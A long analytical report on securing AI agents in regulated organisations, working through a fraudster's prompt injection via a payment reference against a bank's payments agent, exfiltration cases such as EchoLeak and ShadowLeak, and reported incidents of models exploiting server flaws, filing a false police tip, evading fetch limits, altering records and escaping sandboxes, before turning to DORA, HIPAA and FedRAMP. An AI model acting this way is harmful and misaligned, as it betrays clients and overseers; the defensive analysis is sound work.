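| The reference enters the transaction database | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The agent fetches it with A's other rows | Limits the result to A's rows, which include this one | No effect | Keeps the stored history at the bank | Keeps the rows from a model provider |
| The model follows the instruction | No effect | No effect | No effect | More or less likely, depending on the model |
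| The agent writes in the case notes that the bank has already checked the supplier | Limits the false note to A's case | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The agent saves the same claim in memory | Keeps it out of other clients' cases | No effect, because memory outlasts the sandbox | No effect | No effect |
| The agent runs code to upload A's rows to a stranger's server | Limits the loss to A's records | Blocks the upload, if it has a strict egress allowlist | No effect unless the bank adds network limits | No effect |
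| The agent emails A's rows to a stranger | Limits the loss to A's records | No effect, because the bank permits the mail service | No effect | No effect |

The fraudster may want only the false case note, since the aim is to get the bank to release €480,000 and A's other transactions don't help with that. None of the four controls prevents the note, because writing notes in A's case is the agent's job.

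Leading models seldom follow such instructions. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. The fraudster couldn't adapt as well as the testers did, because a bank doesn't tell payers how its agent responded, but could send 100 one-cent payments for €1 plus any fees.

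Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But in tests of agents without their production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A model that resists instructions planted by outsiders in the text it reads may therefore still help a dishonest employee who asks it directly.

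### The confused deputy

The false note is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy, a programmer, described the original case in 1988. A company's compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no right to change that file named it as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

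The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the file, which it did, but not on whose behalf it was writing. In the bank, the payer has no right to write in A's case notes, but the agent does. When the agent writes the false note, the notes system accepts it because the request comes from an authorised program.

Hardy proposed that each request carry its own permission. A user who wants output in a certain file gives the compiler permission to that file, and the compiler uses that permission instead of its own. This works because the compiler can identify which file name came from the user. An agent's harness usually can't determine whether a tool call came from the investigator's question or from a payment reference, since the model received both as text.

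Part of the remedy still applies. If the agent fetches records with the permissions of the person who asked, people can't use it to read files they couldn't open themselves, so the manager in the earlier example couldn't use it to read about a colleague's illness. This doesn't stop an injection during a senior investigator's case, because the agent then has all of the investigator's access.

Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. For the payments agent, the safest blend would be to allow an action only if both the investigator's permissions and the agent's own, much narrower role allow it. Claude Cowork's virtual machine already receives a token with reduced permissions for each session, which the company can revoke without locking out the user.

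### Three ingredients of a leak

In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a rule of thumb for leaks: an agent is dangerous if it has access to private data, reads content that strangers can write and can send information out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal the private data, using the untrusted content to instruct the agent and the outward channel to receive what it sends.

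The payments agent has all three: transactions, payment references and an email tool. It would be useless without the transactions, and the references are often evidence, so the easiest fix is for the bank to remove the email tool and have the agent draft messages for the investigator to send. The rule only covers leaks, though. An agent with no outward channel can still help the fraudster by writing a false case note, which requires only untrusted content and permission to write.

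Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated the full combination in 2025 with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a company's emails and documents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Copilot followed instructions in an email from outside the company, retrieved other company data and encoded it in a web request that the attacker could observe. Nobody had to click anything, and *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack as the first real-world exploit of this kind in a production system.

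Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack was possible, but not that it caused losses. The attack used the access that an organisation had intentionally given Copilot to the organisation's own data, so it did not need to break the separation between Microsoft's customers.

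An earlier Copilot flaw, which a researcher reported in February 2024, leaked data only if the user clicked a link. According to *Trust No AI*, an email with injected instructions made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, and Amazon dealt with a similar one in its business assistant by no longer displaying links. EchoLeak did not need a click, so warning staff about suspicious links would not have helped.

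Self-hosting can make it easier to notice when an agent leaks data. The ShadowLeak attack exploited a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Instructions hidden in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages in a connected Gmail account, put them in a web address and visit it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's monitoring of its own computers could miss it. If a bank runs the harness and its web tools, the same request has to pass through the bank's network, where a firewall can block or at least record it.

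Malicious text can spread within a company without further help from an attacker. After the February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt, staff at Anthropic posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up. Anthropic doesn't report that any did. A bank's fraud team could make the same mistake by pasting a suspicious reference into a case note that another agent later reads.

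### Trouble without an attacker

Agents also misuse access when nobody has attacked them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
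- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web fetch tool.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and says the cases had minimal effect.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, it used a police tip form to claim it had seen someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

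Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general. A bank that writes a list of forbidden actions is likely to leave similar gaps. It may forbid its payments agent to approve transfers or delete records, but overlook that marking a case "low risk" can have the same effect as approval if nobody reads low-risk cases. If the tools instead allow only a short list of actions, the bank doesn't have to foresee every harmful one.

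In simulated deployments, Anthropic has also observed agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who acted on the agent's behalf. The simulations show that a model can damage the integrity of records without an outsider's instruction, but not how often this happens in real deployments.

Models also differ greatly in how often they exploit a gap in their sandbox. Anthropic tested this by weakening a sandbox and counting the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the results for the newest model.

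| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement is large, but 3.1 per cent is still about one scenario in 32. These rates apply only where such a gap exists, so a bank can't treat them as the share of ordinary cases that will go wrong. They may also be too low. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

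Other results suggest that configuration mistakes matter more than breaks in strong isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent evaluations found no model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. The search did find models exploiting misconfigurations, but none of these cases led to a compromise outside the sandbox. However, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 used a real sandbox flaw during a partner's test to read files outside its environment, an incident the company rated as low severity.

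The most serious cases come from hacking tests, which are a poor guide to office work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. A payments agent isn't told to break into anything, so its rate should be far lower. But the test shows what a model may do when its task rewards persistence and it has more network access than the task needs.

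### Isolation as a cap on damage

A defender of isolation can reply that nobody designed it to make agents behave well. Its purpose is to limit the damage when they don't. Anthropic makes this case in its May 2026 post on containment, which divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that a failure could do. In rough terms,

expected harm = probability of failure × damage if it fails

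Better training makes an agent less likely to cause harm, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic writes that twelve months earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access has since become routine. Isolation limits the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause of the failure.

The reply correctly answers the objection that isolation is worthless because it can't stop every injection. But capping the damage is weaker than preventing it, which was the conclusion of the original argument. The cap depends on what the agent can do inside the boundary. Suppose the bank lets an agent release payments, and the payment system limits it to five payments a day of at most €10,000 each. The agent can then wrongly release at most €50,000 a day, whatever the model does. Without those limits, it could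 release everything in the accounts, even if it runs in a perfect sandbox on the bank's own hardware.

The other way to limit harm is to have people supervise each action. Most of the requests Claude Code users saw were probably harmless and deserved approval, so the 93 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless. A bank would need to know how many harmful requests people approve, which it could measure by adding a few fake harmful requests. Users' attention dropped as requests multiplied, which is better evidence against relying on approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that some users avoid the requests by switching off all permission checks.

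Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Watching for a task that goes wrong may be a better use of attention than approving every step. But someone who understands the work has to be watching at the time, and a bank that runs agents on thousands of cases won't have that person for each one.

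A second model can take over some of the supervision. Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83 per cent of the actions in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them go beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode would catch about 8 of the 10, miss 2 and block about 40 harmless actions. Only one blocked action in six would be a real problem, so the people who review the blocks could tire of them too. Anthropic treats auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

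### Controls on actions

Inside the boundary, the bank can limit each action according to how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Action by the payments agent | Can the bank undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Read A's transactions | There is nothing to undo unless someone sees data they shouldn't | Read-only access to the accounts and dates in the case |
| Add a case note | Yes, if the system keeps every version | Permission to add notes but not to edit or delete them, with a label that the agent wrote them |
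| Email the client | No | The agent drafts the message and an investigator sends it |
| Mark a case as low risk | Yes, until the bank releases the money | The agent suggests a rating and an investigator sets it |
| Release a held payment | Often not | No tool for it |

Narrow permissions and read-only access are the most dependable of these controls because the database enforces them. Anthropic observes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that can change live data. An intermediate option is to let the agent read and change files but not delete them, as Claude Cowork can do for a folder, and a case-notes system could do the same. Even a read-only agent can leave the allergy out of its summary, so a hospital should show the doctor the relevant entries of the record beside the summary.

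The bank can also keep strangers' text away from the agent that has the tools. A second agent without tools could read the payment references and return structured facts to the first. Anthropic describes this pattern and warns that it backfires if the main agent trusts the second agent's output more than the original text. A free-form summary from the second agent can still contain the fraudster's instruction. If the harness instead accepts only one of five fixed labels, such as "salary" or "invoice", the instruction can at worst produce the wrong label.

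Approval works best for the few actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email. The approval screen should take the recipient and attachment directly from the mail tool and the payment history from the database. An injected instruction can also shape any explanation the agent writes for the investigator.

Some actions become reversible if a bank adds a delay. The agent could propose a change to a client's risk rating that takes effect the next morning unless someone cancels it. A delay doesn't help if nobody reviews the proposals before it ends, and it doesn't suit urgent work, such as a hospital's emergency prescriptions. A bank can also correct a mistaken ledger entry by adding an opposite one, which leaves both visible. Disclosure can't be reversed, whether the recipient is a stranger or a colleague.

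Activity logs support all of these controls but prevent nothing on their own. As Anthropic points out, once malicious text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call. To find the cause, an investigator needs the session history as well as the mail server's log, so that they can connect the action with what the agent read before it.

Finding the right entry in a large record is hard, even for a company that builds the models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July, but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2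 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic has since added a classifier to its own evaluations that blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. A bank could set up simpler alarms, for instance on any case note that records a supplier check missing from the supplier register. If an alarm exposes the fraudster's reference, staff can use the session histories to find the other cases that included it, and review every note and rating the agent wrote after reading it.

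## How far the controls satisfy the rules in finance, healthcare and government

The bank's supervisor will also want to see its session histories and alarms. The rules in finance, healthcare and government seldom mention workspaces or self-hosted agents. They set duties, such as protecting records or being able to leave a supplier, and the organisation must show how its controls meet them. Many organisations start instead by asking whether the data stays in the right country, but that combines three questions that can have different answers.

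### Where data sits, who can read it and whose law reaches it

Suppose a German bank keeps its client records in Frankfurt with an American cloud company. The data resides in Germany, but the company's support engineers in India can open the records, and an American court may be able to order the company to hand them over.

Anthropic's geographic settings control only where the model runs and where Anthropic stores a workspace's data (*Data residency*). In late October 2026, the setting for where the model runs could be "us" or "global", and the storage setting could only be "us". KIberblick's *EU-Region für Claude* (2026) had reported the same choices in August. A European bank that used Anthropic directly could therefore limit processing to the United States or allow it anywhere, but its data would be stored in the United States either way.

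Within those limits, the bank's administrator can restrict a workspace to "us", after which the API rejects requests that specify "global". Each response includes the location where the model ran, which the bank can log as evidence. Processing only in the United States costs 10 per cent more on recent models.

Cloud companies offer more locations. On Amazon Bedrock, the customer chooses the region through the address it calls. oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that on 1 December AWS opened a preview of Managed Agents that AWS itself runs, in 14 regions including some in Europe. The agent's inputs and outputs stay within AWS, and its tools run in the customer's own AWS account. By contrast, Managed Agents sessions on Claude Platform on AWS are still stored in the United States, according to Anthropic.

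Microsoft has similarly promised European organisations access to Claude in its Copilot assistant within the area where it commits to keep their data (Lamanna, 2026, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*). Bedrock can process requests to some Claude models on servers in India, according to Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India*.

Data on a local server can still be accessible to a foreign company. When Microsoft's Azure cloud hosts Claude in Microsoft Foundry, prompts and retained content stay on Azure, but Anthropic says the retained content includes material flagged for Anthropic's review.

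An AI system on a bank's premises isn't self-hosted if another company operates the equipment, as with AWS's AI Factories. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announces that regulated organisations can use this product to run Claude in their own data centres. The customer supplies the space and electricity, and AWS operates the equipment, according to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026).

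| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Outside company that handles the prompts | Whose law can reach that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, set to "us" | United States | Anthropic | United States |
| Anthropic's API, set to "global" | Any country Anthropic uses | Anthropic | United States, and possibly the country of processing |
| Claude on Bedrock, European region | Europe | Amazon | United States and the EU |
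| Claude in an AWS AI Factory | The bank's building | Amazon | United States and the bank's country |
| Open-weight model on the bank's servers | The bank's building | None | No outside company to reach |

### Why European storage doesn't escape the CLOUD Act

In 2013, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft objected that an American warrant didn't apply to data in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. Under section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, a provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States.

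The section covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which describes the supplier of a hosted agent fairly well. If a European subsidiary holds the bank's sessions and its American parent can obtain them, the order applies in the same way whether the disk is in Virginia or Frankfurt. A European supplier with enough business in the United States may also come under American jurisdiction.

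Under the act, American prosecutors normally need a warrant to obtain the content of stored messages, and a judge must first find probable cause. The provider can also face a conflict of laws, because under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order isn't by itself sufficient grounds for a transfer. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never reach American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened.

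The bank can limit what a supplier can hand over. If it encrypts its stored records and keeps the keys, the storage company can produce only scrambled data in response to an order. This doesn't work for prompts, because the model has to receive them in readable form. With a customer-run backend and zero data retention, the model supplier has little to hand over except identifiers and flagged content. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model supplier has nothing to hand over.

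The bank can still be subject to American law even when it self-hosts. If it has a branch in New York, a court there may order it to produce records from Frankfurt. But the order would go to the bank, which could contest it, whereas a supplier may receive an order and be banned from telling its customer.

### Finance: suppliers, exit plans and card numbers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a bank that uses outside technology suppliers remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties and must keep a register of its technology contracts. If a supplier supports a "critical or important" function, the bank also needs a tested exit plan. Money-laundering investigations probably qualify, since a failure could put the bank in breach of the law.

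A customer-run backend helps with the exit plan because the bank already holds the session history and credentials, but it doesn't remove the bank's dependence on Claude. The bank could reach Claude through Google instead of Amazon without rebuilding its agent, while switching to another model would probably require a new harness too. To test a replacement, the bank could run last month's closed cases through it and compare its findings with the investigators' decisions.

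Self-hosting may not much shorten the register of technology suppliers that DORA requires. DORA's definition of technology services includes digital services that a supplier provides continuously. If Anthropic keeps supplying updates and support for the server software, Anthropic may belong in the register even when Amazon runs the model. Renting a sandbox adds another supplier to the register.

Article 30 requires the contract to name the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and to require advance notice of any change. Anthropic's "global" setting is hard to reconcile with this requirement unless the contract lists the countries. For critical functions, the contract must also set precise service levels and give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. The standard beta terms for Managed Agents are unlikely to meet those requirements.

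DORA doesn't require data to be kept in the EU, as its recitals state. It does let European supervisors oversee the suppliers on which the financial system most depends. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including FIS and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that uses Claude through one of the listed companies therefore has a supplier under direct European oversight, but that oversight doesn't automatically extend to Anthropic.

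American rules have a similar effect but are looser. In their 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, the federal banking agencies expect a bank to examine a supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms, monitor its performance and plan for the end of the contract. The guidance isn't legally binding, but examiners use it when assessing whether a bank operates safely.

The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires financial companies outside banking, such as mortgage lenders, to use access controls, encryption and activity logs, and to assess suppliers periodically. A lender must also dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless it has a legitimate reason to keep it. Neither workspaces nor self-hosting deletes this information on schedule automatically. Vonk notes that the self-hosted Managed Agents server never deletes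 sessions based on their age. The lender has to set a deletion schedule that covers sessions, memory, worker logs and backups.

Card companies impose a private standard, PCI DSS, by contract. It applies to every system that stores, processes or transmits card numbers or could affect their security. A company can reduce the number of systems covered by segmenting its network, but it must then test the separation at least once a year. A workspace label would hardly count as segmentation, since it doesn't stop one machine from reaching another.

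The simplest remedy for the payments agent is to have the query tool return only the last four digits of each card number, so that the full numbers never reach the harness, the session history or the model supplier. The tool still reads the card database, so it remains subject to the standard. It should also search free text for full card numbers, because a payer can type one in the reference line.

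Financial regulators have begun to address agents. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that would also cover agents. The next month, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, mishandle sensitive data and take steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms monitor what agents can access, record their actions and decide where a person must intervene. Isolation addresses part of FINRA's concern about data, but the concerns about authority and approval call for limits on the agent's actions.

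Two banking projects show different ways to meet these duties. With the FIS agent for financial crime, BMO and Amalgamated Bank can meet some of their duties through a supplier they can examine under contract. In December 2025, HSBC announced that it would self-host commercial models from the French company Mistral, including future versions. This keeps its prompts from Mistral, but HSBC must run and secure the models itself. In both cases, regulators still hold the bank responsible.

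### Healthcare: business associates and minimum necessary access

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs hospitals' use of patient data. Its Security Rule requires a hospital to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient records. The hospital must analyse the risks, control access, record activity in its systems and plan for emergencies. It can choose much of the method itself, taking into account its size, costs and technical abilities.

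A company that handles patient data on a hospital's behalf is a business associate, and the hospital must have a business associate agreement (BAA) with it before sharing the data. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this rule even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. A supplier that runs a model in confidential hardware would therefore probably need an agreement too, although the hardware prevents its staff from reading the prompts and may reduce the risk.

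A company that merely sells software to a hospital, and has no access to patient data, isn't a business associate. So a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may not need an agreement with the model's developer. The hospital still has all of the Security Rule's duties.

Another rule requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts, for most purposes, to limit its own staff and software to the minimum necessary data. The limit doesn't apply when a doctor requests records to treat a patient, but it does apply to billing. An agent checking a claim for a broken wrist needs the date, the diagnosis and the treatment, not the patient's psychiatric notes. A billing workspace doesn't enforce this limit if its agent can open every patient's full chart, so the query tool has to return only the fields the claim requires.

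#### Which versions of Claude a hospital may use

Anthropic offers a business associate agreement, but it doesn't cover every product. In its documentation from November and early December 2026, Anthropic lists Managed Agents as not eligible for HIPAA, including when they use self-hosted sandboxes. This is consistent with the fact that tool results from those sandboxes still go to Anthropic's servers.

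| How the hospital runs Claude | Status under Anthropic's BAA |
|---|---|
| Managed Agents, hosted or with a self-hosted sandbox | Not eligible |
| Managed Agents, fully self-hosted | No HIPAA exception, although there is one for zero data retention |
| The hospital's own harness, calling Anthropic's Messages API | Eligible features covered |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Covered if the hospital also has the HIPAA configuration |
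| Claude Platform on AWS | Not available |
| Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version | Outside Anthropic's BAA; depends on the cloud company's terms |
| Self-hosted environments for Claude Code | Not available in the HIPAA configuration |

The fully self-hosted version is hard to judge. Anthropic says it excludes Managed Agents from both HIPAA coverage and zero data retention because it stores their sessions. That reason doesn't apply when the hospital hosts the whole backend, and a BAA can cover ordinary calls to the Messages API. HIPAA itself doesn't forbid this design.

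Anthropic says the HIPAA exclusion applies to all parts of Managed Agents, and it makes an exception for the self-hosted version only under zero data retention. It also excludes beta features from its business associate agreement (BAA) unless it lists them as eligible. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat the self-hosted version as covered without written confirmation. If it sends requests through Bedrock instead, it needs to check that its agreement with Amazon covers the model and any other AWS service it uses.

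Once a hospital turns on HIPAA readiness, the API rejects most requests that use ineligible features, including Anthropic's code execution and web fetch tools and the feature that condenses long conversations on Anthropic's side. The hosted harness condenses conversations automatically. If the self-hosted server uses the same API feature, long cases could fail partway through, so the hospital should ask whether it does before testing the agent on real records.

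A hospital can build an agent covered by Anthropic's business associate agreement (BAA) today by writing its own harness around the Messages API. Anthropic lists prompt caching, web search, and tools for commands, text editing and memory among the covered features. The agent can also use external MCP servers, but the BAA doesn't cover the data they send to other companies. If the agent sends a patient's name to a scheduling company, the hospital needs an agreement with that company.

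Smaller details can also take patient data outside the BAA's protection. The BAA covers only the organisation that accepted it, so a hospital group with several Anthropic organisations needs one for each. Anthropic doesn't expect patient data in workspace names. Patient data also mustn't appear in the definitions that set the format of the model's answers, because the API stores those separately and with less protection. Anthropic's exception for flagged content still applies under a BAA.

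#### The proposed Security Rule

In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule. Hospitals can currently treat some safeguards as "addressable", meaning they may document a reasonable alternative, and the proposal would end most of that flexibility. It would require encryption and multi-factor login, with few exceptions. Hospitals would also have to segment their networks, map where patient data moves, and be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours. They would generally have to fix critical flaws within 15 days, and obtain written verification of each business associate's safeguards every year.

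The department's regulatory agenda later listed May 2026 as the target for a final rule. The existing rule applies until a final one takes effect. The proposal would make some good practices mandatory for agents. A map of data movement would have to show the model supplier, the sandbox and every connector. A separate workspace might make that map easier to explain, but it wouldn't segment the hospital's network.

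The largest published hospital deployments use hosted services. *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (January 2026) names HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital among the first organisations to roll out ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI offers a BAA, audit logs, a choice of data location and customer-managed encryption keys. These hospitals evidently didn't conclude that HIPAA requires them to run the model on their own premises. But the product is mainly an assistant for staff, so its use is weaker evidence about agents that change patient records on their own.

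### Government: authorised clouds and classified networks

American federal agencies generally use cloud services that have passed a security assessment under FedRAMP, a shared programme. The assessment level is Low, Moderate or High, depending on how much harm a breach could do. An agency can reuse the assessment, but one of its officials must still accept the remaining risk and authorise the system.

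A FedRAMP authorisation covers a defined set of services. If a benefits agency runs its agent's harness in an authorised cloud but connects an unassessed web search service, the cloud's authorisation doesn't cover the search service. If the agency moves the backend into its own data centre, FedRAMP may no longer apply to the backend, but the agency itself has to assess and monitor it under federal security law.

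FedRAMP High restricts data and processing to the United States or places under its jurisdiction. The Defense Department sorts cloud systems further, into impact levels:

| Level | Information | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or less sensitive | Commercial cloud with logical separation |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Stronger logical separation |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Generally physical separation from customers outside the federal government |
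| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | A closed environment for classified work |

A provider's workspace can't meet the level 5 separation requirement by itself, because different customers' workspaces may share machines. The provider needs to run the workspaces in a separate government environment, where they could keep two offices' cases apart.

AWS GovCloud is one such environment. Verified public-sector security teams have been able to use Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 there for cyber defence since 30 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). Each agency still has to check that its authorisation covers the particular model, because running in an approved region doesn't make a model approved.

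Classified work requires accredited facilities, cleared staff and separate networks. Amazon and Microsoft run closed clouds for Secret and Top Secret work, so the work doesn't always have to happen in the agency's own building. An AI agent in one of these clouds can't call an ordinary model API, so it needs a model that the cloud offers or that someone brings in.

Los Alamos National Laboratory got a proprietary model on its own hardware, which few organisations have the bargaining power to obtain. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories.

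A federal agency needs more than security approval before it lets an agent decide someone's benefits. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires agencies to test AI systems and assess their effects before putting them to "high-impact" uses. Agencies must also provide human oversight, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Running the benefits agency's agent in an air-gapped data centre wouldn't stop it from changing an income from €1,400 to €14,000, so the applicant would need a way to challenge the decision.

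### A European test of who controls the supplier

France's SecNumCloud certification addresses the reach of foreign law. The French cyber security agency, ANSSI, requires a certified cloud service to store and process customer data in the EU, and the provider to have its headquarters there. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 per cent of the company, and all such shareholders together no more than 39 per cent. The provider must also show that foreign law can't give others access to the customer's data.

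These conditions require much more than choosing a European region. Amazon would fail the ownership test even if all its servers were in Paris. An AI Factory on a bank's own premises would also fail it as long as Amazon operates it.

American technology can still qualify if a European company controls it. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs a cloud based on Google's software and obtained the certification in December 2025. Google's staff don't operate the service. S3NS therefore has much stronger grounds to resist an American order for customer data than a Google subsidiary would have.

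The certification leaves two gaps. S3NS depends on Google for software updates, so American export rules could affect those updates even if they can't reach its data. The certification also covers only the service S3NS submitted, so if an agency's agent runs there but calls a model elsewhere, the prompts leave the protected environment.

### Do regulators require on-premises hosting?

None of the rules discussed here requires an ordinary bank, hospital or benefits agency to run the model in its own building, although suppliers and security teams sometimes treat on-premises hosting as a legal requirement. Several of the rules do limit the location to a particular country or region.

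| Rule | What it requires about location |
|---|---|
| DORA | The contract names the countries; no duty to stay in the EU |
| US bank guidance and the Safeguards Rule | No fixed place; the company must manage its suppliers |
| PCI DSS | No fixed place |
| HIPAA | No fixed place; HHS allows storage abroad if the hospital meets the other duties |
| GDPR | Transfers outside Europe need a legal basis |
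| FedRAMP High | The United States or places under its jurisdiction |
| US defence contracts for cloud services | The United States or its outlying areas, unless the data is on department premises or the contracting officer permits another place |
| SecNumCloud | The EU, with limits on foreign ownership |
| French certification for hosting health data | The European Economic Area |
| German tax records | Germany or another EU country, unless the tax office permits another place |
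| Indian payment data | Storage in India |

KIberblick argues that the German tax rule is a stronger reason than the GDPR to insist on European storage. The GDPR permits transfers under certain conditions, whereas the tax code specifies where records may be kept. How far the tax rule applies to an agent's session history depends on what the history contains. A copy in the agent's log may matter less if the bank's accounting system in Frankfurt holds the official record. But if the log is the only evidence of why someone changed an entry, the bank would be wise to keep it in the EU.

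The Reserve Bank of India lets companies process payment data abroad but requires them to delete it there and store it in India, normally within a day. An agent supplier would conflict with that rule if it kept session histories containing payment data outside India until the customer deleted them. Even if the supplier processes requests in India, the customer still has to check where it stores the histories.

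Organisations may still have good reasons to choose on-premises hosting. A client contract may require it, or an internal policy may be stricter than the law. It can also make compliance easier to prove, because the organisation holds more of the evidence and depends on fewer suppliers. Anthropic presents its self-hosted service mainly as a response to customers who want agents with deep access to stay in their own environment. Regulators may welcome this security preference even if they have not required it.

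The preference for self-hosting can also work against compliance. A small hospital that moves its agent in-house may avoid one BAA but lack the staff to protect the server. HHS would judge whether the hospital's safeguards were reasonable for its risks, and the server's location would be only one factor.

### When a government cuts off the model

Exit plans usually concern a supplier that fails or raises its prices, but in June 2026 the US government made two leading models unavailable within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

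Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

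The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials knew of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. For a bank, the speed of the cutoff matters more than the dispute. Anthropic had no notice period to pass on to customers, and those who had paid and followed every term lost access along with everyone else.

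The case is limited evidence about dependence on older models, because both models were new. Anthropic records that the data retention policy introduced with them had taken effect only three days earlier. Few banks can have built essential work on them by then. Fortune (2026) reports that other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cyber security and technology companies.

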